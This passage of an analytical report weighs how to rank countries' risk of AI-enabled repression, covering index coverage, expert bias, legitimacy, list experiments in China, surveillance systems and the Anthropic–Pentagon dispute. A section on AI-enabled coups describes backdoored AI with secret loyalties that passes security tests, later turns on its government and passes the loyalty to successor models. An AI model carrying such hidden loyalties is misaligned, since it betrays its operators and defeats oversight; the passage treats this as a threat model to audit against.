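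The smaller list also affects the finding, reported by Hendrix and Jahangir, that only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in free countries. Vesteinsson said at the launch that the 38 countries contain about 71 percent of all users (Hendrix 2026, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*). The other 29 percent live in unrated countries, so the true share of users in free countries could be anything from 9.1 to about 38 percent. Among users in rated countries, it is about 13 percent.

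The main danger for a ranking is that readers will assume a missing country is safe. Positions also stop being comparable, because a country that was 30th of 72 could be 15th of 38 without any change in its score. Someone who needs wider coverage could carry over the paused countries' 2025 scores and mark them as old. This would work for a year or so in stable countries, but it would fail after a coup or revolution, when a new score is most needed. V-Dem's digital indicators cover far more countries and would be a better substitute, although they measure somewhat different things.

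### What the evidence misses

Outsiders can only record the repression they hear about. Suppose one government jails 1,000 people for their opinions and a tenth of the cases become known, while another jails 150 and the local press reports nine-tenths of the cases. The records will show 100 cases in the first country and 135 in the second, so the less repressive government will look worse.

The uncertainty can be large. In Iran, Vesteinsson puts the number of people killed in January in the thousands and notes that some estimates reach 30,000. The government had imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days, which stopped people from organising and from sending out evidence. In the United States, by contrast, the same report includes details of an individual case, in which Tennessee police jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme.

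Successful repression leaves even less evidence, because the police have fewer critics to arrest once people are too frightened to criticise the government. *Freedom on the Net* partly corrects for this with a question on self-censorship, but that question is worth only four points, compared with six for penalties such as arrests.

Expert ratings can correct for secrecy better than counts can. An expert who knows that a country holds political trials behind closed doors can rate its repression as severe without a list of prisoners. But the rating may then reflect the country's reputation, which can be out of date. Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to these measures, notes that subjective measures leave more room for bias, while more objective ones can miss what is hard to measure. Agreement between the two kinds of measure is therefore stronger evidence than a high score on either one.

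Scores also lag behind events. *Freedom on the Net 2026* appeared in October but covers nothing after May. V-Dem's March report ends with 2025, so the American midterm elections of November 2026 can affect its scores only in the next edition. V-Dem's list of countries moving towards autocracy is slower still, because a country joins it only after small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on the Electoral Democracy Index. V-Dem then backdates the start of the decline. The threshold avoids false alarms, but a country like Halvia could pack its court and merge its databases well before it appeared on the list.

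### Have the experts become too pessimistic?

Little and Meng argue that the global decline in democracy may partly be an illusion. Using measures that require little judgement, they found that ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Winners' vote shares have, if anything, fallen, and leaders evade term limits no more often than before. More journalists are in prison, but fewer die for their work. They suspect that years of news about backsliding have made the experts who rate countries harsher. V-Dem's model would not correct for this, because it adjusts for some experts being stricter than others but assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time.

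They accept that leaders may also be using subtler methods that objective measures miss. This is a particular concern for AI-enabled repression, because a government that reads private messages may still win elections by ordinary margins. The number of journalists in prison, a more direct measure of repression than any election result, did rise.

Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers replied in the same journal. Their paper, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, argues that easily observed facts cover only part of democracy and have their own errors and biases. A later V-Dem study, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), tested the charge of pessimism by surveying 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought that global democracy had declined over the past decade. A randomly chosen half of the experts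 answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered it afterwards.

If thinking about global decline makes experts more pessimistic about their own country, the first group should have given lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.31 and the other group 0.35, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also asked about the quality of local restaurants, and those ratings fell significantly, from 0.71 to 0.63, when the global question came first. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their pessimism about the world from affecting their judgement on the subject they know.

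The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Nearly all the experts already believed in a global decline, so one extra question could hardly give them a new belief, and years of bad news may affect them more than a reminder does. The two effects, 0.04 for democracy and 0.08 for restaurants, are also too close and too imprecise to show that experts protect one judgement from bias but not the other. In a second, more reassuring analysis, experts' actual V-Dem ratings followed their views of their own country more closely than their views of the world, though the link with the world did not disappear. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Helmke, Rau and colleagues found no signs of such bias in 19 rounds of surveys on American democracy, but they say that they could not test Little and Meng's hypothesis directly.

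The most plausible answer lies between the two sides. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel et al., 2024) used observable facts to predict the scores of three well-known indices. It found that backsliding began later and was milder than some of the indices suggest, and that Freedom House's scores matched recent facts least closely. The paper predates the sharp US decline in 2025.

Some of the alarm about democratic decline also comes from weighting countries by population. By V-Dem's simple average of countries, democracy is back at its 1995 level, 10 percent below its peak. When V-Dem weights countries by population, democracy is back at its 1978 level, down 30 percent, largely because of India and other populous states. Little and Meng mostly use simple averages.

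This dispute matters less for ranking countries than for claims about the global trend. If every expert became harsher by the same amount, the order would not change, although some countries near a threshold would drop into a lower class. The order would change if experts became harsher mainly towards countries that are often in the news, such as Hungary or the United States. Lower scores for those countries could still reflect real decline as well as bias. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng agree with their critics that democracy is eroding in at least some countries.

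### Funders and standards

Governments with low scores often accuse Freedom House of serving American interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because the US government funded much of *Freedom on the Net* for years. During that time, however, Freedom House kept lowering the American score in *Freedom in the World*. That score has fallen 12 points since 2005, more than the score of any other country rated Free except Nauru and Bulgaria.

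Freedom House could still favour American allies even though its score for the United States has fallen. Comparing its scores with those of V-Dem, which is based at a Swedish university, is one way to check. V-Dem places Saudi Arabia, an American partner, in its lowest group with China and North Korea. If Freedom House consistently rated such partners higher than V-Dem did, that would support the charge of favouritism.

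Its present funders include the Dutch foreign ministry and Google, which creates new conflicts of interest. One of the 21 questions, for example, concerns how technology companies handle users' data. Freedom House marked the United States down in 2025, citing specific events that anyone can check, such as the detention of foreign nationals over what they had posted online. Some readers may still suspect that it did so because it had lost its grant. So far, a funder's decision has most clearly affected how many countries the index covers.

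The complaint of Western bias is partly about values. Freedom House judges countries by international human rights standards, especially the article on free expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A government that puts public order first will object to losing points for censorship. But the questions are public, so a critic can leave out the disputed ones and add up the rest. Iran would still score badly because of its 88-day shutdown and mass imprisonment. The choice of questions matters more in the middle of the ranking, where a few points can move a country several places.

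### Does past repression predict the use of AI?

No study seems to have directly tested how well repression scores predict a government's later use of AI. Feldstein found that regime type is a poor guide to which governments buy AI surveillance, and Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police bought more of it after unrest. A record of repression is probably a better guide to how a government will use the technology once it has it.

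Australia bans children under 16 from major social media platforms and lets the companies choose among several ways of checking age. In April 2026 Turkey's parliament passed a bill, not yet fully approved by the end of May, that would send every age check through a government identity system, in effect tying accounts to real names. Turkish authorities routinely arrest people for criticising the president online, so there is good reason to expect them to use the link against critics.

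Past scores can be misleading when a government falls. Bangladesh had the largest improvement in *Freedom on the Net* for two years running after an uprising removed Sheikh Hasina in 2024. A forecast based on scores from her time in office would have missed that improvement. Some repression continued after her removal, however, and by May 2026 more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges, mostly over coverage that seemed too favourable to her party.

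A mild record can also mislead, because it may only mean that repression was too difficult. The Chinese counties that Xu studied made more political arrests after linked databases made opponents easier to find. If AI makes this even easier, some governments with few recorded abuses will commit more. Meridon's few dozen political arrests could mean that judges still restrain the police, or that the police do not yet know whom to arrest, and its score would be the same in both cases.

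## Why does state legitimacy matter to the ranking?

A government may have a mild record of repression because most people accept it and it has few opponents to silence. Political scientists call this acceptance legitimacy. The word also has a moral meaning, and a country's risk score can rise or fall depending on which meaning an analyst uses.

### A right to rule and a belief in it

A state is legitimate in the descriptive sense if the people it governs believe it has a right to rule, and in the normative sense only if it has that right. The sociologist Max Weber traced the belief to tradition, faith in an exceptional leader, or trust in legal rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out rival accounts of where the right comes from. John Locke held that it requires the consent of the governed, and that a ruler who suspends natural law loses it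 even with their consent. John Rawls asked whether the state's use of force is justified. Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified if following its orders helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgment would.

A government can easily be legitimate in one sense but not the other. A regime that controls the schools and the news may persuade nearly everyone that it has the right to rule, and a fairly elected government may be deeply unpopular. David Beetham takes a middle position, that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the governed. An outsider can then judge legitimacy by comparing a ruler's conduct with what people value, instead of relying on what they say about the ruler.

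The distinction matters in practice because AI propaganda could, over several years, strengthen citizens' belief in the state without giving the state any better right to rule. If a ranking treated that belief as a sign of safety, successful propaganda would lower the country's risk score.

### What a state can do that a company cannot

Amodei places AI companies below states partly because they lack a state's legitimacy, so it would be illegal or at least very suspicious for them to build much of what an AI autocracy needs. To link street cameras to tax records, tap phones and detain the people its model flagged, a company would have to steal government data, break wiretapping laws and commit kidnapping. An interior ministry could do the same things with a new law, a budget and its existing police. If the ministry ordered 10,000 drones, most people would assume they were for defence, but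 the same order from a software company would attract investigators.

The ministry has legal authority, which courts, banks and suppliers recognise. Dictatorships have this authority as well as democracies, whether or not their people believe they should have it and whether or not they deserve it. Legal authority therefore raises the capacity of nearly every state. It is a good reason to rank states above companies, but it is little help in ranking states against each other.

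The gap narrows where no law applies or where companies and governments work together. Amodei notes that the US government can buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. A contractor running such a system would act with the state's authority and supply the skill the state lacked. A company could also use its chatbot to shift users' opinions without any police, and perhaps without breaking any law. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to do this, stockpile military hardware, or let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability.

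His low placement of companies is therefore convincing for physical coercion but much less so for persuasion. It would also be wrong for a company that a government depended on too heavily to refuse.

### Consent as a licence

Legitimacy also affects who analysts think should have AI. Amodei wants to arm democracies with it because he thinks they have the best chance of countering autocracies that use it. His argument is mostly about results, but voters' consent also supports it, because voters can remove a government that misuses its power.

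Voters can authorise a government to rule them, but they cannot consent on behalf of foreigners, and electing a government does not mean approving everything it might do. Supplying a state with AI because it is legitimate also increases its capacity for misuse. An analyst who gives a democracy a low risk score should therefore review that score after the country receives AI chips and models.

### Why an accepted government may repress less

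*The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) explains the survival of autocracies by legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation is the process of winning support, either through results such as economic growth or through attachment to an ideology, a nation or a leader. Repression is the use or threat of physical sanctions to punish people and deter others. Co-optation ties powerful people, such as generals and business owners, to the regime through posts, contracts or corruption. Gerschewski's later work, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, matches each pillar to a different threat: legitimation controls the masses, repression stops the opposition from organising, and co-optation holds the elite together.

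Public support reduces the opposition a government has to repress, and repression alone takes too many resources to sustain for long. On this account, a popular government has less use for AI surveillance than an unpopular one.

But Gerschewski calls the link between legitimation and repression the "Achilles heel" of the structure. A crackdown can reduce support for a government, which creates more opposition and leads to further crackdowns. A strong ideology can also justify harsh repression to its believers. He expects two stable kinds of autocracy. One combines ideological support with both harsh and subtle repression. The other relies on economic performance, patronage and subtler repression, in which he includes surveillance. Both would have a use for AI surveillance, even with broad public support.

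Gerschewski drew on individual cases and said a systematic comparison was still to come. His theory also concerns whole populations, while repression often falls on a minority, and a government can be popular with most of its citizens partly because of how it treats that minority.

### How many people have to agree?

Rulers need their own staff, as well as the public, to see their rule as legitimate. Soldiers and police who accept a ruler's right to command will carry out orders that others would refuse, so legitimacy inside the security forces can make repression easier. If they don't accept that right, their refusal can stop a crackdown. Amodei fears that AI will remove this check by leaving too few "fingers on the button". He argues that trained professionals are more likely than an automated drone army to object to an unlawful order.

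In a hypothetical case, a ruler has a force of 10,000 and needs 8,000 of them to fire on a crowd, but only 5,000 are willing, so the operation fails. With armed drones, he would need only 50 operators. If just one member of the force in 20 were still willing, he would have 500 to choose from, so he could carry out the order even though his support within the force had fallen by nine-tenths.

In Gerschewski's terms, automation makes both repression and co-optation cheaper because the ruler has fewer people to pay and keep loyal. The ruler then has less reason to seek anyone else's support.

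Many other people would still have to build, maintain and supply the drones and their AI. Their refusal is a useful check only if they know what their work is for and can stop it in time. The entries below are rough judgements.

| People the ruler needs | Would they know the purpose? | When would a refusal take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police facing the crowd | Yes | At once |
| Officers who check alerts and make arrests | Usually | Within days |
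| Engineers who run the models | Often | Within days or weeks |
| Power station workers | Seldom | Within hours, but hospitals would lose power too |
| Datacentre repair staff | Seldom | After months, as machines fail |
| Drone factory workers | Partly | After months, once stocks run down |
| Foreign chipmakers | Seldom | After years |

Automation first removes the people at the top of the table, whose refusal is most effective. Those further down could weaken a regime over several years, but they could hardly act in time to save a crowd from attack. Some of them also live abroad, so foreign companies and governments take over part of the check on the regime from its own citizens. This foreign check matters less for a state that makes its own chips.

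Most surveillance still depends on many people. The campaign in Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials on home visits, and by the earlier estimate, reading a country's messages would require more than 15,000 officers to review false alerts. Better AI could take over much of that review, but people would still have to make the arrests. The loss of human restraint is therefore mainly a future risk, and a serious one in states that are automating their police and armies.

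Human forces do not reliably restrain rulers either. The Iranian authorities killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 without an automated army. Automation changes less where a ruler already has enough men willing to carry out such orders than where soldiers might refuse.

Amodei proposes building restraint into the weapons. Courts or a legal panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. Either safeguard would help in a country whose courts can enforce their decisions, but a government that controls both its courts and its weapons could remove it.

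### Four ways to measure legitimacy

Gilley (2006), in *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, scored 72 countries on how far citizens treat the state as rightfully holding power. His index uses nine indicators from around 2000, in three groups:

- views of legality, from survey questions about human rights, the police and the civil service
- views of justification, from three survey questions about the political system and the share of protests that involve violence
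- acts of consent, from voter turnout and the share of revenue that comes from taxes that are relatively easy to evade

Justification counts for half of the total and the other two groups for a quarter each. Gilley also published a version that uses only the six survey questions, and the two versions give some autocracies very different scores.

| Country | Full index, out of 10 | Rank | Surveys only, out of 10 | Rank |
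|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7.62 | 1 | 8.20 | 5 |
| United States | 6.82 | 8 | 7.12 | 15 |
| Azerbaijan | 6.78 | 9 | 5.99 | 26 |
| China | 6.58 | 13 | 8.50 | 2 |
| Egypt | 5.01 | 40 | 8.64 | 1 |
| Russia | 2.27 | 72 | 1.49 | 71 |

Egypt came first in the surveys, but a mass uprising brought down its president about a decade later. A high score therefore offers little assurance about the future. The uprising does not prove that the answers were false, because opinion can change a lot in ten years.

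Fear can also affect Gilley's behavioural indicators, because frightened people may vote when officials tell them to and stay away from protests. He acknowledges that fear and repression may distort the scores of authoritarian states. He gave justification extra weight partly because it tracked political stability better than the other groups of indicators did, so the index should be expected to correlate with stability.

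The choice of method also affects legitimacy scores. In *State Legitimacy*, Gilley (2012) compares a rival measure with a replication of his own measure for eight Latin American countries. The correlation was only 0.55, so the two shared about 30 percent of their variation.

The Fragile States Index, which ranks countries by their risk of instability, has a State Legitimacy indicator that mixes the two meanings. Its questions cover public confidence in the government, but also corruption, political rights, fair elections, riots, assassinations and armed insurgents. A state could improve on some of these by becoming fairer and on others by crushing its opponents. Adding this indicator to a repression score would also count the lack of political rights twice.

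*Claiming the right to rule* (Tannenberg, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes V-Dem's expert ratings of how rulers in 183 countries justified their rule from 1900 to 2019. The ratings cover claims based on ideology, the leader's personal qualities, legal procedure and performance. They don't measure whether anyone believes these claims, but they may help assess a country's vulnerability to authoritarianism. In Russia, the government emphasised Vladimir Putin himself more after 2012, as the economy worsened and he concentrated power. *Regime Legitimation Strategies (RLS), 1900 to 2018* (Tannenberg, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) also reports a growing emphasis on the leader in Turkey and India, and more nationalist and conservative claims in Hungary and Poland. A move away from legal justifications is worth watching for, although it may come only after the courts have begun to weaken.

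Trust surveys provide the longest record of public opinion. *Comparative Estimates of Public Trust in Government Across 116 Countries, 1973–2020* (Tai, 2025) uses a statistical model to make different national surveys comparable. But trust in a government differs from acceptance of the state, since a voter can distrust the prime minister and still think the elections were fair. The model also cannot recover people's real opinions if they were afraid to share them.

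### How fear inflates stated support in China

A list experiment lets people express a dangerous opinion without admitting to it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and give one group three harmless statements. The other group gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.40 statements on average and the second with 2.05, the difference of 0.65 means about 65 percent agree with the sensitive statement.

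Two online surveys in China used this method in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people chosen to match the census on age, gender, income and province. The same respondents also answered the questions directly.

| Opinion | Asked directly, June | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| Government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |
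| Would not protest, out of fear | About 5% | Nearly 40% |

The 5 percent comes from the 64 percent who said they would not protest, 8 percent of whom gave fear as the reason. Direct answers to the first three questions overstated support by roughly 25 to 35 percentage points. Even so, at least half of the respondents appeared to support the government. The true figures may be lower, because some people may have feared that the authorities could see their online answers.

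China scored 8.50 out of 10 on Gilley's survey-only version, which put it in second place. If fear had inflated that score by 2.5 to 3 points, the corrected score would be between 5.5 and 6, and China would fall to roughly 25th to 30th. The exact places mean little, because the surveys are 20 years apart and use different questions, and the scores of other autocracies would probably need correcting too.

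The clearest sign of fear came from ethnic minorities. When asked directly, they were more likely than the Han Chinese majority to say they supported Xi, but in the list experiment their support was about 20 points lower than that of the Han. Direct surveys can therefore show the highest support for a government among the people it treats worst.

Other research finds less concealment. *In Search of Self-Censorship* calls the evidence from authoritarian systems limited, and cites a list experiment in Russia that concluded Putin's high ratings were largely sincere. An earlier list experiment in China found little or no exaggeration, but its face-to-face interviews may have made people more careful. The size of the distortion varies too much for a single correction to work for every autocracy.

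AI surveillance could make all of these surveys less reliable. People who think the state reads their messages have little reason to trust a promise of anonymity, even in a list experiment. Measured support could then rise because surveillance has spread.

### Should legitimacy raise or lower the score?

Legitimacy, in the sense of a justified right to rule, should lower a country's vulnerability score if the analyst measures it by restraints on the government, such as fair elections, independent courts and protected rights. Legitimacy also gives some reason to expect that a government will be less willing to misuse AI. It should not lower the capacity score, because a fairly elected government can do as much with its datacenters as any other government could with the same ones. Freedom House and V-Dem already score these restraints, so a ranking that uses their data does not need a separate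 legitimacy score.

Popular belief in an autocracy's legitimacy should not lower its risk score. The effect of that belief on repression is uncertain in theory, and fear distorts measurements of it most where the danger is greatest. If 90 percent of people in Meridon, the rich one-party state, told a pollster that they supported the government, an analyst would learn little about how the government treats the other 10 percent.

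Surveys are more informative in a democracy where people speak freely, but high support can still indicate either a lower or a higher risk of authoritarianism. Halvia's prime minister might be very popular while packing the constitutional court, and his popularity would make him harder to stop. Low trust in the courts would also be a warning, because few voters might object to losing them.

Public acceptance of a government should lower a country's risk score somewhat if people can withdraw that acceptance and officials can refuse unlawful orders. The reduction should shrink as the government automates its police and army. An analyst could start by estimating how many people must cooperate for the state to detain a thousand citizens, and whether any of those people could refuse without being punished.

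## Where do democracies belong in the ranking?

Fair elections and independent courts lower a country's vulnerability only while they restrain its government in practice. Amodei doubts that they always will, and he ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second in risk, behind China and ahead of every other autocracy. Few democracies are in this group, and the United States produces far more leading models than any other democracy, so the ranking is mostly a judgement about that country. Democracies like the Netherlands or the imaginary Halvia need a separate assessment.

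### The case for a high place

The United States belongs at or near the top on capacity. It has most of the world's AI compute, and its security agencies already use frontier models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from a case described below, records that intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon has also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026, its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

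A government needs only a few hundred chips to read a country's messages, so the American lead in AI matters less for domestic surveillance than the country's intelligence agencies, which have large budgets, skilled staff and long experience of intercepting communications. The law is the main thing that stops them from using these resources against the population, and much of it predates machine analysis. Legislators and judges mostly wrote rules about how the government may obtain information, and paid less attention to what it may infer from information it already holds, because that analysis used to take so many people.

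### How bought data escapes the warrant rule

When American police want to force a company to hand over private records, the Fourth Amendment often requires them to get a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a week of location records held by a phone company. But federal agencies can also buy location records from data brokers, who get them from the makers of phone apps that track their users. Because the brokers sell the records willingly, agencies have taken the view that they don't need a warrant.

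Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations in this way. He was defending his company in a dispute, but he adds that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns. He argues that each record reveals little on its own, but an AI model can combine thousands of them into a full picture of someone's life.

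If an analyst needed four hours to turn one person's records into a profile, profiling 260 million American adults would take roughly 520,000 analysts a full year. Assuming 50,000 tokens of records per person, the small model and 580 chips in the earlier estimate could process them all in about 13 days, for less than $400,000 in rented computing.

The data would cost extra, and the profiles would contain mistakes because brokers' records are patchy. The calculation also isn't evidence that any agency has done this. But it suggests that staff shortages once protected Americans where the law did not, and that AI can remove that protection without a change in the law.

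### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme danger in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research group Forethought. They argue that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy, and describe three ways this could happen.

One risk is that a head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each replacement removes someone who could have refused an order. This could happen openly, through a series of ordinary purchases, if nobody specified what the systems should do when given an unlawful order.

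Another route is secret loyalty. The people who build an AI system could train it to serve them while it appears to serve the customer. Military robots might pass every security test, then turn on the government after the army had deployed them. If a disloyal model helped build its successors, it could pass its secret loyalty on to them.

The last route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have sole use of AI that surpasses human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. They could use it to gather power until nobody was able to stop them.

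These arguments concern future systems, so they are evidence of vulnerability but not of present misuse. Exclusive access is mainly a danger in countries with frontier developers, so the United States and China are far more exposed to it than other countries. Secret loyalty could affect more countries, since a small democracy that buys its military AI abroad might get systems secretly loyal to a foreign company or government. Two of the three routes are also open to company executives, which makes Amodei's decision to rank AI companies last harder to defend.

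Exclusive access may be hard to keep, because rival companies and open-weight models are usually close behind, but a company that kept its strongest model private could have a longer lead than outsiders knew. Plotters inside a company would also have to hide their work from colleagues, although hiding it gets easier as AI does more of the research.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI for a coup, audits for secret loyalties, wider sharing of the most powerful capabilities, and several independent suppliers for critical government systems. These measures are more useful for a ranking than a guess at the probability of a coup, because an analyst can check whether a country has adopted them.

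### Six systems in six countries

For evidence of what democracies do with AI now, the broadest comparison is still the one by Sania and colleagues. At each of their ten stages, which include purchase, testing and oversight, they looked for features that support one of six characteristics of authoritarian rule:

- coercive capacity, the executive's control over force and intimidation
- erosion of accountability
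- symbolic safeguards, which exist but do not bind anyone
- information control, which includes invasive surveillance
- anticipatory repression, or acting against people before they have done anything
- boundary control, the exclusion of particular groups

Flock Safety, a private American company, has licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Its customers include businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens, who own the footage but get no legal or ethical training. The network connects to state and national databases, some of which are reportedly often wrong or out of date, so police may stop a driver because of an old error. Informal sharing between residents and police gives federal agencies a way around state privacy laws. The government gets information from private owners that it might not be allowed to collect itself, as it does from data brokers.

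In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition. Auditors from the University of Essex found that operators had wide discretion to decide when its use was proportionate. Procedures varied between deployments, and Britain had a patchwork of recommendations rather than a specific law.

Amsterdam's welfare department built SlimmeCheck to flag applications that might be fraudulent. In testing, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship or with non-Western nationalities. The city worked with outside evaluators and disclosed the results of a pilot. Officials then abandoned the system, citing evidence that it performed worse than the existing one.

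Lavender had by far the gravest consequences, because the Israeli military used it to choose people to kill. Investigative reports put its error rate at 10 percent and said analysts spent 20 seconds on each target, checking only that he was male. The military says its analysts verify each target against international law and its own rules. Lavender also treated frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, though many people in a war zone have to make them.

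Moscow's Sfera draws on passport records and public service databases, and its developers trained it partly on images from an app used to expose people's identities. A 2022 Russian law restricts the handling of biometric data but exempts the police and security services. Besides the 141 people detained over protests, past demonstrators reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had taken place.

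The sixth system is the Xinjiang platform. The table summarises what Sania and colleagues found, with the regime classes they used.

| System | Regime class | Authoritarian characteristics | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock, United States | Liberal democracy | Coercive capacity, eroded accountability, symbolic safeguards | Expanding |
| Face-recognition vans, Britain | Electoral democracy | Coercive capacity, eroded accountability | Expanding |
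| SlimmeCheck, Netherlands | Liberal democracy | Boundary control | Dismantled |
| Lavender, Israel | Electoral democracy | Coercive capacity, eroded accountability, symbolic safeguards, boundary control | Reportedly out of use, unconfirmed |
| Xinjiang platform, China | Closed autocracy | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control | Expanding |
| Sfera, Russia | Electoral autocracy | Coercive capacity, eroded accountability, information control, anticipatory repression | Expanding |

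Sania and colleagues conclude that the type of regime does not account for the features that enable abuse.

### Does the type of regime matter?

The study's own results suggest that regime type may matter more than this conclusion allows. Anticipatory repression and information control were recorded only in the two autocracies, China and Russia. If a characteristic appeared in two of the six systems at random, the chance that they would be those two is one in 15. That is weak evidence, especially since checking six characteristics makes a chance match more likely. The classification is also debatable, since a national network of licence-plate cameras could reasonably count as invasive surveillance. But arresting people before they have protested is among the main things most people fear from AI in the hands of the state, and the study documents it only in the two autocracies.

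Symbolic safeguards show the opposite pattern and appear only in the United States and Israel. A safeguard has to exist before anyone can ignore it. An index that simply added up these features would therefore give a country with an ineffective check a worse score than a country with no check at all.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Sania and colleagues needed systems that were in use or had been tried, and that enough people had written about in English. Suppose democracies and autocracies each run 100 such systems, and five are seriously abused in the democracies and 60 in the autocracies. A researcher who studied three abused systems from each group might find them very similar, although abuse was 12 times as common in the autocracies.

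Sania and colleagues also deliberately ignore scale, so a city's welfare pilot and the platform used in Xinjiang's mass detentions each count as one case. With only one system per country, it is hard to separate the effects of the regime from those of the technology's purpose. A better test would compare the same technology under several regimes, for example by recording whom the police stopped after a facial recognition match in London and in Moscow.

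The study left restraining features for later work, so the best evidence on restraint is what happened to the systems afterwards. Officials dismantled only Amsterdam's system, SlimmeCheck. Of the six countries, only the Netherlands would still count as a liberal democracy if V-Dem's 2026 downgrade of the United States replaced the older classification. This fits the case for democratic institutions, but SlimmeCheck was still a pilot, so the city lost little by giving it up. Auditors, published test results and city officials willing to act on them stopped it, and the study does not mention a court. Reporters also examined the system closely.

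Flock's camera network keeps expanding in the United States, even though the country has auditors, reporters and courts. Nobody can switch the whole network off, because thousands of customers each control their own cameras. The company also cannot detect when users abuse them. Courts and a free press probably restrain a system better when one office is responsible for it. Corporate secrecy also makes scrutiny harder. Investigators have published more technical detail about the Xinjiang platform than about Flock.

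### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company can restrain a democratic government. Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

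On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

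The two sides describe the stakes differently. Amodei argues that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He objects to fully autonomous weapons only for now, because he thinks today's models are too unreliable and the necessary oversight does not exist. Anthropic also says that operational decisions belong to the military.

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected that a supplier wanted a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal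 Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that commanders cannot plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

Parnell and Amodei may both be right about surveillance if they mean different things by it. A contract for "lawful" uses would forbid recording Americans' phone calls in bulk without a warrant, which would be illegal, but would allow buying their location records and having Claude analyse them if that is legal, which it might be. Congress could settle much of the surveillance dispute by requiring a warrant for bought data.

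Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She noted that the whole justification was a four-page memo. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting sabotage.

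In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's view that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential and had not punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. The judges held that balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

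The courts also saw the technical risk differently. The appeals judges stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted. Lin found that in one such incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial model, which has stricter limits than Claude Gov. She also found that Anthropic cannot see into, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it.

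A developer with no access to a model after delivery could still have built in a secret loyalty beforehand, so Michael's fear of hidden backdoors is reasonable as a general concern about military AI. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. If the Pentagon is worried about backdoors, independent audits of all its suppliers would do more good than banning one.

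For a ranking, the dispute is evidence about how well the American government is constrained. The government tried to punish a company that insisted on limits beyond those in the law, but the company could refuse in public, sue and win at least once. A Chinese AI company that defied the Communist Party would have no comparable court to turn to. The case should not raise the American score for present misuse, because Amodei's statement does not accuse the Pentagon of having used Claude for mass surveillance.

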